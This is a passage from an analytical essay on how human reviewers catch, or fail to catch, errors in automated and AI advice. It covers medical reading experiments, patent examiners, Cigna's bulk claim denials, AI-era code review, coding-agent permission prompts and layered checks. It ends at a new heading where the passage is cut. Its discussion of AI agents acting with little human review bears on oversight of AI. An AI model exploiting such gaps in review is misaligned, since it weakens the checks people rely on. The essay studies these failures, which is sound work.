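The table includes one experiment not described above. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents assessed simulated breast-imaging cases with a language model's estimate of cancer risk. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong.

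| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Compared with | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 12 of 40 | 59.9 | Right advice | 19.8% |
| Same, moderately experienced | 12 of 40 | 56.5 | Right advice | 24.8% |
| Same, very experienced | 12 of 40 | 36.8 | Right advice | 45.5% |
| Lyell and colleagues, missing alerts | 3 of 6 | 28.7 | No alerts | 22.2% |
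| Same, false warnings | 3 of 6 | 56.9 | No alerts | 35.7% |
| Taib and colleagues, unmarked cancers | Deliberately high | 32 | No AI | 39% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | 14.0, averaged over all six cases | Right advice | Not reported |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Not reported for the 25% threshold | None on average | No AI | Not reported |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 10 of 10 | 23.1 | 90% right advice | 58.3% |
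| *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* | 150 of 300 | 16.7 | Right advice | 67.3% |

Where the comparison is with no aid, a simple relation connects the two measures:

catch rate = accuracy without advice − accuracy lost to wrong advice

Both terms on the right apply to cases where the advice was wrong. A 30-point loss therefore leaves a catch rate of 60% if reviewers would have caught 90% of the errors alone, or 20% if they would have caught 50%. Lyell's students were closer to the second case. They caught only about half of the dangerous prescriptions without software, so with better alerts alone, they would still miss many errors whenever an alert was missing.

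No group in the table reached the 80% catch rate assumed for the caseworker. At these groups' rates, she would have missed between 16 and 40 of her 50 wrong flags instead of ten, giving a residual error rate of 1.6% to 4.0% even if a colleague corrected all her false alarms.

### Reviewers who resist wrong advice

The best-known evidence that reviewers can resist wrong advice comes from real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score calculated from public records to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the model should have produced. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required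 a supervisor's approval.

These were trained staff handling actual families, and nobody had told them they were in an experiment. Unlike many laboratory participants, they also had independent information. A worker hears what the caller alleges, which the score leaves out, so she can notice when a low score does not fit the allegations.

The finding shows that the workers could tell good scores from bad ones to some degree, but it doesn't show that they caught most of the bad ones. If workers followed 80% of correct scores and 60% of incorrect ones, they would be distinguishing between them but catching only 40% of the incorrect ones. "Wrong" in this study also means different from the score the model was intended to produce, and that intended score could itself misjudge the danger to a child.

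Experience protected some readers in the laboratory too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. The AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms in some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks, but only 23.3% with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

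That last result conflicts with the mammography study, where very experienced readers still followed many wrong suggestions. Each experience group in the aneurysm study contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the experts. The tasks also differ, since a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look and what to check, while a suggested category for a whole mammogram does not. In the breast-imaging simulation, advanced residents also resisted wrong estimates, but early-stage residents did not.

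The pathologists resisted both good and bad advice. They crossed the threshold to side with the AI in only 67 of 560 aided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues found that the more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Relying on it less lowers the risk from wrong advice, but it also means rejecting some correct advice.

People's beliefs about the source of advice may also matter. In a grading experiment published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, Goulas and colleagues found that an AI label changed how experts corrected otherwise identical recommendations. But in an earlier experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A catch rate measured with anonymous advice may therefore not hold once reviewers know the software's name and reputation.

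### What changes outside the laboratory

Dratsch's readers used a simulated product, so the researchers could choose which images it got wrong. A real system has its own pattern of failure. It may do worst on blurred or unusual images that people also find difficult, in which case reviewers would catch fewer of its errors than laboratory results suggest. It may instead make absurd mistakes that any radiologist would spot. For this reason, Rosbach and colleagues used a working detector. It performed very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because many came from collections other than the one used to train it.

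The error rates are also far above those of most systems in use. Researchers need enough wrong recommendations to analyse, and an aid that failed once in 200 cases would require thousands of readings. High error rates inflate the share of wrong final decisions much more directly than they distort the catch rate. If reviewers catch a fifth of the wrong advice, bad advice makes 24% of final decisions wrong when 30% of the advice is wrong, and 0.8% when 1% is wrong.

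It is uncertain whether they would still catch a fifth. People who see frequent errors have more chances to become suspicious, so an aid that seldom fails might get less scrutiny than these experiments suggest. Schlicker's results support this weakly at best, because most participants did not notice even constant failures.

Volunteers reading archived mammograms had less reason to check the advice than a doctor facing a patient, because their mistakes harmed nobody. Some evidence suggests, though, that motivation helps only up to a point. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They studied what they call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25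 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. In a later experiment, participants did better when they were paid for correct answers and given feedback, but wrong answers from the AI still lowered their accuracy. A small payment for a puzzle is a much weaker incentive than professional responsibility, and the participants were not experts reviewing work in their own field.

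Many of the medical participants had little practice with the tools they were using. Only 5.8% of Lyell's students had any training in electronic prescribing. In the heart-sound study, 16.7% of participants had used digital auscultation before, and 45.8% reported no professional experience. People who have worked with a system for a year may know which of its warnings to ignore, but they may also have stopped checking the warnings they trust. The experiments were too short to show which effect is stronger.

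Participants also had less information than they would at work. The physicians in Schlicker's study heard a recording and saw the patient's sex and age group, but could not examine the patient or look at other test results. The Allegheny study suggests that such independent information helps reviewers recognise bad advice. On the other hand, a ward has distractions and competing tasks that a quiet test room does not.

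Trials in working clinics avoid many of these problems, but they usually measure how well the reviewer and the AI perform together. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, according to Sánchez. In the completed trial, specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence that the combination can work well when the advice is usually good. But these figures don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, and a hospital that switched to a less accurate product could not assume that they would catch the additional ones.

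## What happens to a review step that is rushed, rarely needed or skipped

A catch rate measured in an experiment holds for the conditions of that experiment, and conditions in offices keep changing. The caseload grows, the software improves, someone adds a button that approves 50 files at once, and the staff who learned to do the work by hand retire. Any of these changes can lower the catch rate, even if the written procedure still requires a person to review every case.

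### Less time for each case

A caseworker who spends five minutes on each of 50 files works for 250 minutes. So does one who spends 30 seconds on each of 500. How much the second caseworker misses depends on how detection builds up with time. One common assumption is that each extra minute helps less than the one before:

catch rate = 1 − exp(−*a* × *t*)

Here *t* is the time per file in minutes and *a* measures how fast she finds errors. If five minutes gives a catch rate of 80%, *a* is about 0.32, and 30 seconds gives a catch rate of 15%. Suppose 5% of flags are wrong:

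| | 50 files, five minutes each | 500 files, 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 2.5 | 25 |
| Caught | 2 | 3.7 |
| Missed | 0.5 | 21.3 |
| Residual error rate | 1% | 4.3% |

The hurried caseworker catches more errors per day than an unhurried one, which a manager could present as higher productivity, but she also misses more than 40 times as many. The formula may overstate how many she catches because it assumes that even the first few seconds of review help. If she needs a minute to open the file and find the wage history, she will catch nothing in 30 seconds.

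Field evidence on time per case comes from patent examiners. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied the US Patent and Trademark Office, which gives examiners less time per application each time they move up a pay grade. An examiner of artificial-intelligence inventions gets 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

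The patent office must grant an application unless the examiner gives a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason is supposed to grant it.

Frakes and Wasserman used more than a million applications to follow individual examiners through their promotions. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners did not simply receive better inventions. The same examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after the researchers controlled for years of experience. In the upper grades, where examiners stay long enough to track, the grant rate jumped on promotion and eventually declined gradually.

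The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Promoted examiners relied less on obviousness rejections, which take the most work because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Among patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, those granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

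Promotion to the top two steps also gives examiners the right to sign decisions alone, so lighter supervision could explain some of the increase there. It cannot easily explain the increases at lower grades, unless supervisors informally check examiners' work less closely as they are promoted.

Nobody knows which applications deserved refusal, so the study does not give a catch rate. If half the applications deserved refusal and every extra grant was a mistake, a 10.3-point rise in the grant rate would mean the catch rate fell by about 21 points.

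The direction of the error depends on which decision takes less work. If confirming a flag in the benefits office took one click and rejecting it required a written explanation, a rushed caseworker would confirm more wrong flags, for the same reason that a rushed examiner grants more weak patents.

### Why time pressure sometimes improves results

In experiments with automated advice, time pressure has improved results in some cases and worsened them in others. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarizes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller. With enough time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. In a related experiment with a simulated drone, time pressure also helped when the aid was highly reliable, but made results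 worse when it was unreliable.

In the luggage-screening experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022), people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people working with an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when people saw its advice after making their own assessment.

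Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of their pathologists' estimates. Wrong AI estimates led the pathologists to abandon correct judgements about as often with the limit as without it. But under the limit they gave the AI's estimates more weight, and their errors were larger when those estimates misled them.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring overall accuracy instead of the catch rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flags are wrong and the caseworker's objections are final. If she works carefully, she catches 40 of the wrong flags but also rejects 95 of the 950 right ones, leaving 105 wrong decisions. If she rushes, she catches only 8 but rejects only 19 right ones, leaving 61. The office makes fewer mistakes when she rushes, even though her catch rate drops from 80% to 16%, and it would make only 50 if she accepted every flag.

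The advantage disappears when the software is poor. If 300 of the 1,000 flags are wrong and her rates stay the same, careful work leaves 130 wrong decisions and hurried work leaves 266. An office can therefore get better results after speeding up its reviewers, then make many more wrong decisions when the software gets worse.

### When errors are rare

Research on monitoring grew after the Second World War because radar operators had missed signals late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell within the first half hour of a two-hour session. A caseworker's task differs from watching a dial, but she can also become worse at finding errors when they are rare.

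In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, published in Nature in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that people missed more targets when targets were rare. Their participants looked for tools among other objects on cluttered screens. They missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16% when one screen in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner on screens without a tool when tools were rare.

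For a human reviewer, better software makes errors rarer. If the same miss rates applied to the benefits office, improving the software would have this effect:

| Share of flags that are wrong | Reviewer's miss rate | Errors caught per 1,000 flags | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 84 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 7 | 0.3% |

The better software is still worth having. However, if an office assumed its reviewer would keep missing 16% of errors, it would expect a residual error rate of 0.16%, and the actual rate would be nearly twice that.

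A reviewer can catch fewer errors without losing any ability, simply by becoming less willing to object. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates the two. It measures ability as

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an example with *d′* fixed at 1.645. If the reviewers accept a false-alarm rate of 20%, they catch 78.9% of errors. At 5% they catch 50.0%, and by the same formula they would catch only about 25% at 1%.

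It can be sensible for a caseworker to become less willing to object. When only one flag in 1,000 is wrong, most of her suspicions will be mistaken, and checking is less often worth the effort. But if she has also stopped looking at the cases, telling her to be more suspicious will not be enough.

Wolfe's participants had no automated adviser, and nobody was harmed when they missed a tool. The monitoring experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues also found no clear effect of the software's failure rate. Finding out how strongly rarity affects a particular reviewer requires measuring her own work.

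### Signing in bulk

Suppose the caseworker has confirmed several hundred flags of the same kind and found almost nothing wrong. Her office then adds a screen that groups such flags and lets her confirm a whole page at once. Each claimant's record still carries her name, but she has not opened the files. In practice she has bypassed the review, and this is harder to spot than an official exemption because the records show a completed review.

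ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna had reviewed claims in much this way. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on a claim with the test or treatment and flagged combinations the company did not accept. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to the report, they rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours instead of 100.

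Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a tool for paying doctors faster for routine procedures, and said the review denied no one care because it took place after treatment. That timing would reduce the harm from a wrong denial, although the patient could still be billed, but it is not evidence that doctors caught more errors. A doctor cannot search a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the process could catch few errors that depended on the patient's history.

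Patients filed a proposed class action in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

At Cigna, signing in bulk made errors more likely to be refusals, whereas lack of time at the patent office led to more approvals. In both cases, the easier decision for the reviewer was the one the process had already prepared.

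### How a rational worker stops checking

A reviewer may also stop checking without pressure from a manager or any bias towards machines. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI system, and how much effort to spend checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. When she delegates, the chance of a correct result is

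*p* + (1 − *p*) × *h* × *w*

where *p* is the chance that the AI gets the task right, *h* is the share of its errors that she catches and *w* is her own chance of success. Catching more errors takes more effort, with diminishing returns. She weighs her own reward for success and penalty for failure against that effort. Her employer usually loses more from a failure than she does.

Her payoff is linear in the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating all of them or none. She therefore does everything herself, delegates everything and checks, or delegates everything without checking.

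A small improvement in the AI can lead a worker to switch from doing a task herself to delegating it, even when that lowers the success rate. In an example using the paper's default payoffs, a worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own and cannot judge the AI's output at all. A success is worth 14 units more to her than a failure, and doing the task herself takes 1.4 units of effort. If the AI is right 64% of the time, delegating would lose her 14 × 0.11 = 1.54 units from less frequent success, which is more than the effort she would save, so she keeps doing the work. If the AI is right 66% of the time, the loss is 14 × 0.09 = 1.26 units, which is less than the effort saved, so she delegates everything and the success rate drops from 75% to 66%.

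A worker who can check the output behaves differently. With both of the model's ability parameters set to 0.5, she catches 40% of the AI's errors when the AI is right 65% of the time and 21% when it is right 80% of the time. Once the AI is right 87.5% of the time, she stops checking. Final accuracy still rises over this range, from about 76% to 87.5%, because the AI's improvement outweighs the effect of her reduced checking.

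Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from real work, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases when working alone. With AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. These results fit a worker giving up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

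Unlike the worker in the model, real reviewers have habits and don't know how accurate the software is. When Huang and colleagues let the worker overestimate the AI, she delegated more and the employer was worse off in more situations. Limited time also led workers to check less.

### Skill that fades between failures

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and others compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Gan and Gan report that the adenoma detection rate in these unaided procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

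This rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so it is not a catch rate. If half of the patients had adenomas, the doctors' catch rate would have fallen from about 57% to 45%. The study was observational, so the drop could have come from differences in the later patients or from doctors making less effort when the AI was off. Still, it measured how well doctors find problems when the software does not point them out, which is the skill that matters in a reviewer.

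Research on other skills suggests that reviewers could lose their ability to review if they rarely practise it. Gan and Gan cite evidence that people lose mental skills faster than physical ones without practice, and that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. Reviewing a file depends almost entirely on mental skills.

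Gan and Gan ask how much skill an organization would choose to maintain. In their model, staff check work for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. Practice and training cost money, and unused skill fades. While the checker works, human skill also helps to find errors, but it adds less as the checker improves, so the organization spends less on maintaining it. These are the simulated detection rates after the checker has worked for a long time:

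| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization in this simulation bears the full consequences of every missed error and makes no planning mistakes. With the best checker, it cuts routine practice to zero because failures are rare enough to make this the better choice on average. Over a long run that includes both working and failed periods, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During failures, however, the rates are 41.3% and 23.0%, respectively.

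Gan and Gan calculated these figures from values they chose, not from workplace data. Their result also depends on human skill substituting for the checker. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, which would give the organization a reason to maintain more skill.

If staff lose 10% of their skill each period and retraining after a failure takes four periods to help, they must begin with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the skill they need. The recovery in the table assumes that the organization notices the failure at once. If the software keeps running but no longer suits the work, nobody has a reason to start retraining.

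### Software review under heavy load

Several of these pressures now affect programmers. In most software companies, a programmer proposes a change to the code as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the main version. With AI tools, programmers can write changes much faster, but people still read at about the same speed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2.

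Total volume grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a review that included a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 earlier pull requests:

| | Before | April 2026 |
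|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed with a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The company filled much of the gap with automated review, which rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically. The median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month while approvals without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if people were running out of time. An approval without comment does not prove that the reviewer skipped the code, since a good change may need no comment.

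The reviewers did not single out AI-written code for less attention. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public code from 224 organizations. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. In the group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, and it later fell below 30%.

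Public projects often record even less of their review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of pull requests that AI agents had written in popular projects. Maintainers may read a change without recording a review, so this figure is an upper limit on the share that nobody examined. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI also closed without an explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, those from people with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members, although such contributors are less likely to know what a change might break.

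### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts, which undo faulty changes, did not increase as a share of pull requests, and the merge rate declined slightly, from 91% to 85%. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since a large increase in broken code would probably have led to more reverts.

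It is much weaker evidence about the catch rate. If *v* is the chance that someone notices an escaped error and reverts the change, then

revert rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) × *v*

where *e* is the share of changes that contain an error and *c* is the reviewers' catch rate. Three quite different situations can produce the same 2% revert rate:

| Changes with an error | Review catch rate | Escaped errors that lead to a revert | Revert rate |
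|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 2% |

In the second row, better code makes up for poorer review. In the third, twice as many errors escape review as in the first, but people notice only half as large a share of them. That could happen if fewer people read the code. Security flaws and designs that are hard to maintain may also take longer to become apparent than the study lasted, and a programmer may fix a fault in a later change instead of reverting the original.

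The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that, among developers using AI at April 2026 levels, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. The company could therefore have more problems overall even with fewer per change.

### Permission requests from coding agents

A coding agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. Like any agreement rate, this figure doesn't show how many of the bad requests users catch. If 10% of the requests should have been refused, users caught at most 70% of the bad ones. If only 1% should have been refused, users could have caught all of them or none.

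Frequent harmless requests create the conditions described above because users must make many decisions, with little time for each and few reasons to refuse. Many users then let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so they were still supervising it. They monitored its work and could stop it, instead of approving each step, but this catches a harmful command only if the user sees it in time.

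## When the weakest step sets the error rate of the whole system

An office that doubts its caseworker can add a second reviewer, a check on the incoming records or a proofreader for the letters. The number of wrong decisions that remain depends on which errors each check can detect. In some arrangements one good check makes up for several bad ones, but in others a single neglected step accounts for most of the remaining errors, and improving the other steps makes little difference.

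### When one good check is enough

Suppose 5% of the model's flags are wrong. The caseworker is overworked and catches only 10% of them, but a senior colleague reviews everything she confirms and catches 95% of the errors that reach him. If a flag that fools her is no more likely than any other to fool him, and the office corrects every error that either of them finds, then

residual error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) = 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.225%

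Each added check multiplies the remaining error rate by its own miss rate. The colleague alone would have left an error rate of 0.25%, so the caseworker's poor reviewing does little harm. In this arrangement, a small improvement to the best check can reduce errors more than a large improvement to the worst. Raising the caseworker's catch rate from 10% to 50% would cut the remaining errors by 44%, while raising the colleague's from 95% to 99% would cut them by 80%.

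The residual error rate here cannot exceed *e* × (1 − *c*), where *e* is the error rate before review and *c* is the share of errors that the best check catches. This limit holds however bad the other checks are, and even if the checks tend to miss the same errors, although the weaker ones may then add almost nothing. It assumes that the best reviewer works as hard as they would alone.

Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) analysed goods that benefit a whole community but depend on voluntary contributions. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, and the shortfall is worse than when contributions add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reported experiments that matched this prediction. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*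 applied the idea to the reliability of computer systems. In its best-shot model, only the person with the most to gain relative to the cost of effort does any work, and everyone else relies on her. Two people reviewing the same file are close to the best-shot case, because the claimant is safe if either finds the mistake.

The psychologist James Reason compared layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The comparison fits the caseworker and her colleague, since a wrong flag has to get past both of them. It fits less well when an error enters after most of the checks.

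### When each check sees different errors

Now suppose the office has three checks, each for a different kind of error. A clerk compares a few records with the employers' originals. The caseworker reviews flags but assumes the records are correct. A proofreader compares each letter with the decision in the file. None of them can see the errors that the other two look for.

| Where the error enters | Entry rate | Catch rate | Left uncaught | Share of the total |
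|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 2% | 10% | 1.80% | 84% |
| Flags | 3% | 90% | 0.30% | 14% |
| Letters | 1% | 95% | 0.05% | 2% |
| All | | | 2.15% | |

The residual error rate is now a sum instead of a product:

residual error rate ≈ *e*₁ × (1 − *c*₁) + *e*₂ × (1 − *c*₂) + *e*₃ × (1 − *c*₃)

It is an approximation because a decision with two uncaught errors counts twice. If the errors occur independently, the exact figure is 2.14%.

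If the office trains its caseworker until she catches 99% of wrong flags, the total falls by 13%. If it raises the clerk's catch rate from 10% to 50%, which still leaves a mediocre check, the total falls by 37%. Even a perfect caseworker and a perfect proofreader would leave 1.8% of decisions wrong. This is the lower bound that the weakest step sets, however good the others become:

residual error rate ≥ *e* × (1 − *c*) for the weakest step

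The bound holds whether or not the steps are independent. It fails only if errors cancel out, as when an employer reports wages twice and a clerk then halves the total by mistake.

No step contributes more errors than the weakest one, so with *n* steps the total is also at most *n* times the weakest step's contribution. In the three-step office, the total must lie between 1.8% and 5.4%. With many steps, the weakest step's contribution may be a poor guide to the total. If ten steps each leave 0.2% of decisions wrong, the total is about 2%, and perfecting any one of them removes only a tenth of the errors.

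Engineers call a system in series if it works only when every part works. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives the example of a ten-step task in which each step succeeds 95% of the time. The whole task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and making one step perfect would raise this only to 63%. The task fails so often because it has many steps that each fail occasionally, rather than one especially weak step.

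*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies the same multiplication to production, which it describes as a series of tasks in which any mistake can ruin the product. Output in the model depends on all the workers' success rates multiplied together, not just the lowest rate, so an improvement anywhere helps. The theory's name suggests a focus on the weakest part because it refers to the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

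If three workers succeed at 90%, 99% and 99% of their tasks, the product comes out right 88.2% of the time. Raising the lowest success rate by one percentage point adds 0.98 points to that figure, only slightly more than the 0.89 points gained by raising either of the others by the same amount. The weakest step deserves attention mainly because it has more errors to remove.

### The least-checked step and the weakest step

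Most systems lie between these two arrangements. An error faces only the checks that come after it, so errors that enter early usually face more of them. If *m* is the chance that every later check misses an error from a given step, then

residual error rate ≈ the sum of *e* × *m* over all steps

The weakest step has the highest *e* × *m*. It is often also the least-checked step, which has the highest *m*, but a badly checked step does little damage if few errors enter there.

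*Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) investigated drug errors in 11 units of two American hospitals over six months in 1993. Each drug passed through a chain of steps: a doctor ordered it, staff transcribed the order, the pharmacy dispensed it and a nurse gave it to the patient. The researchers interviewed the people involved and counted 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have done so.

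| Stage | Errors | Caught before reaching the patient | Catch rate | Uncaught | Linked to an actual injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 | 48% | 67 | 41 |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 | 33% | 27 | 2 |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% | 25 | 4 |
| Administration | 126 | 2 | 2% | 124 | 40 |
| All | 334 | 91 | 27% | 243 | 87 |

Nurses made 86% of the catches, including 55 of the 63 ordering errors that were caught. They are the last to handle the drug, so they can catch mistakes from every earlier step, but nobody comes after them to catch theirs. This largely explains the 2% catch rate for administration errors in the bottom row of stages. Administration, the least-checked step, accounted for 51% of all uncaught errors.

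Staff caught a smaller share of transcription errors than of ordering errors, but far fewer transcription errors went uncaught because fewer occurred in the first place.

The answer changes again if one counts injuries, with ordering and administration errors almost equal at 41 and 40. The companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), attributes 56% of the errors behind preventable injuries to ordering and 34% to administration. By that measure the weakest step was ordering, even though it had the highest catch rate of the four, so a hospital that looked only for its least-checked step would have overlooked it.

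The two papers differ partly because Leape and colleagues could assign one event to several stages. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the researchers recorded an error for the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse, since each could have prevented it. Some of the 126 administration errors are therefore failures to catch someone else's mistake. The table also omits errors that staff never noticed and that left no trace in the patient's record, so the true catch rates may be lower. The hospitals still relied mostly on handwritten orders.

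The weakest step also varies from place to place. *Incidence and determinants of medication errors and adverse drug events* covers children treated at Nekemte Referral Hospital in Ethiopia in early 2014. Staff there caught only 20 of 235 ordering errors, compared with eight of 12 transcription errors and 15 of 21 dispensing errors. The 215 uncaught ordering errors outnumbered all 179 errors made in giving the drugs, so ordering was a weaker step than administration even if staff caught no administration errors.

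### When some cases skip the check

Most of the remaining errors can also come from a small group of cases that never reach an otherwise excellent check. Suppose again that 5% of flags are wrong. The caseworker properly reviews 90% of all flags and catches 95% of the errors in those cases. The other 10% go through a fast route, where a glance at the summary screen catches 10% of their errors.

| Route | Share of cases | Catch rate | Wrong decisions, as a share of all cases |
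|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 90% | 95% | 0.225% |
| Fast route | 10% | 10% | 0.450% |
| Both | 100% | 86.5% | 0.675% |

The fast route handles a tenth of the cases and produces two thirds of the wrong decisions. It would produce half of them even if it handled only 5.3% of the cases. If the office raised the catch rate of its full review from 95% to 99%, the number of wrong decisions would fall by 27%. If it instead moved half of the fast-route cases to the existing full review, the number would fall by 31%.

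An office that quotes only the 95% gives a misleading picture. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, 32% of code changes had no human review by April 2026. If those changes contained errors as often as the others, only the automated reviewer could have caught 32% of all errors, even if the human reviewers were perfect.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally common on both routes, but a sensible office would send its simplest cases down the fast route. If only 1% of the fast-route flags are wrong, that route contributes 0.09% and the full review still contributes 0.225%. The fast route is then no longer the weakest part of the system, even though it is checked the least. The office can rely on this result only if it has measured the error rate of its "simple" cases rather than assumed that it is low.

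### When every check uses the same faulty record

Adding reviewers does not help if the mistake is in the material they all use. Suppose 1% of claims contain wages that an employer reported twice, and another 4% have errors that a careful reader could find in the file. Three people review every claim, and each catches 80% of the findable errors that reach them. If the reviewers err independently, the share of claims with findable errors falls from 4% to 0.032%. The doubled wages match everything else in the file, so all three reviewers accept them and the 1% remains.

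The residual error rate is 1.032%, and 97% of it comes from the records. A fourth equally careful reviewer would reduce it by 2.5%, while a clerk who phoned employers and found half of the doubled wages would reduce it by 48%.

Comparing the reviewers' decisions with one another would not expose the problem, since all three would agree.

### When someone can choose the route

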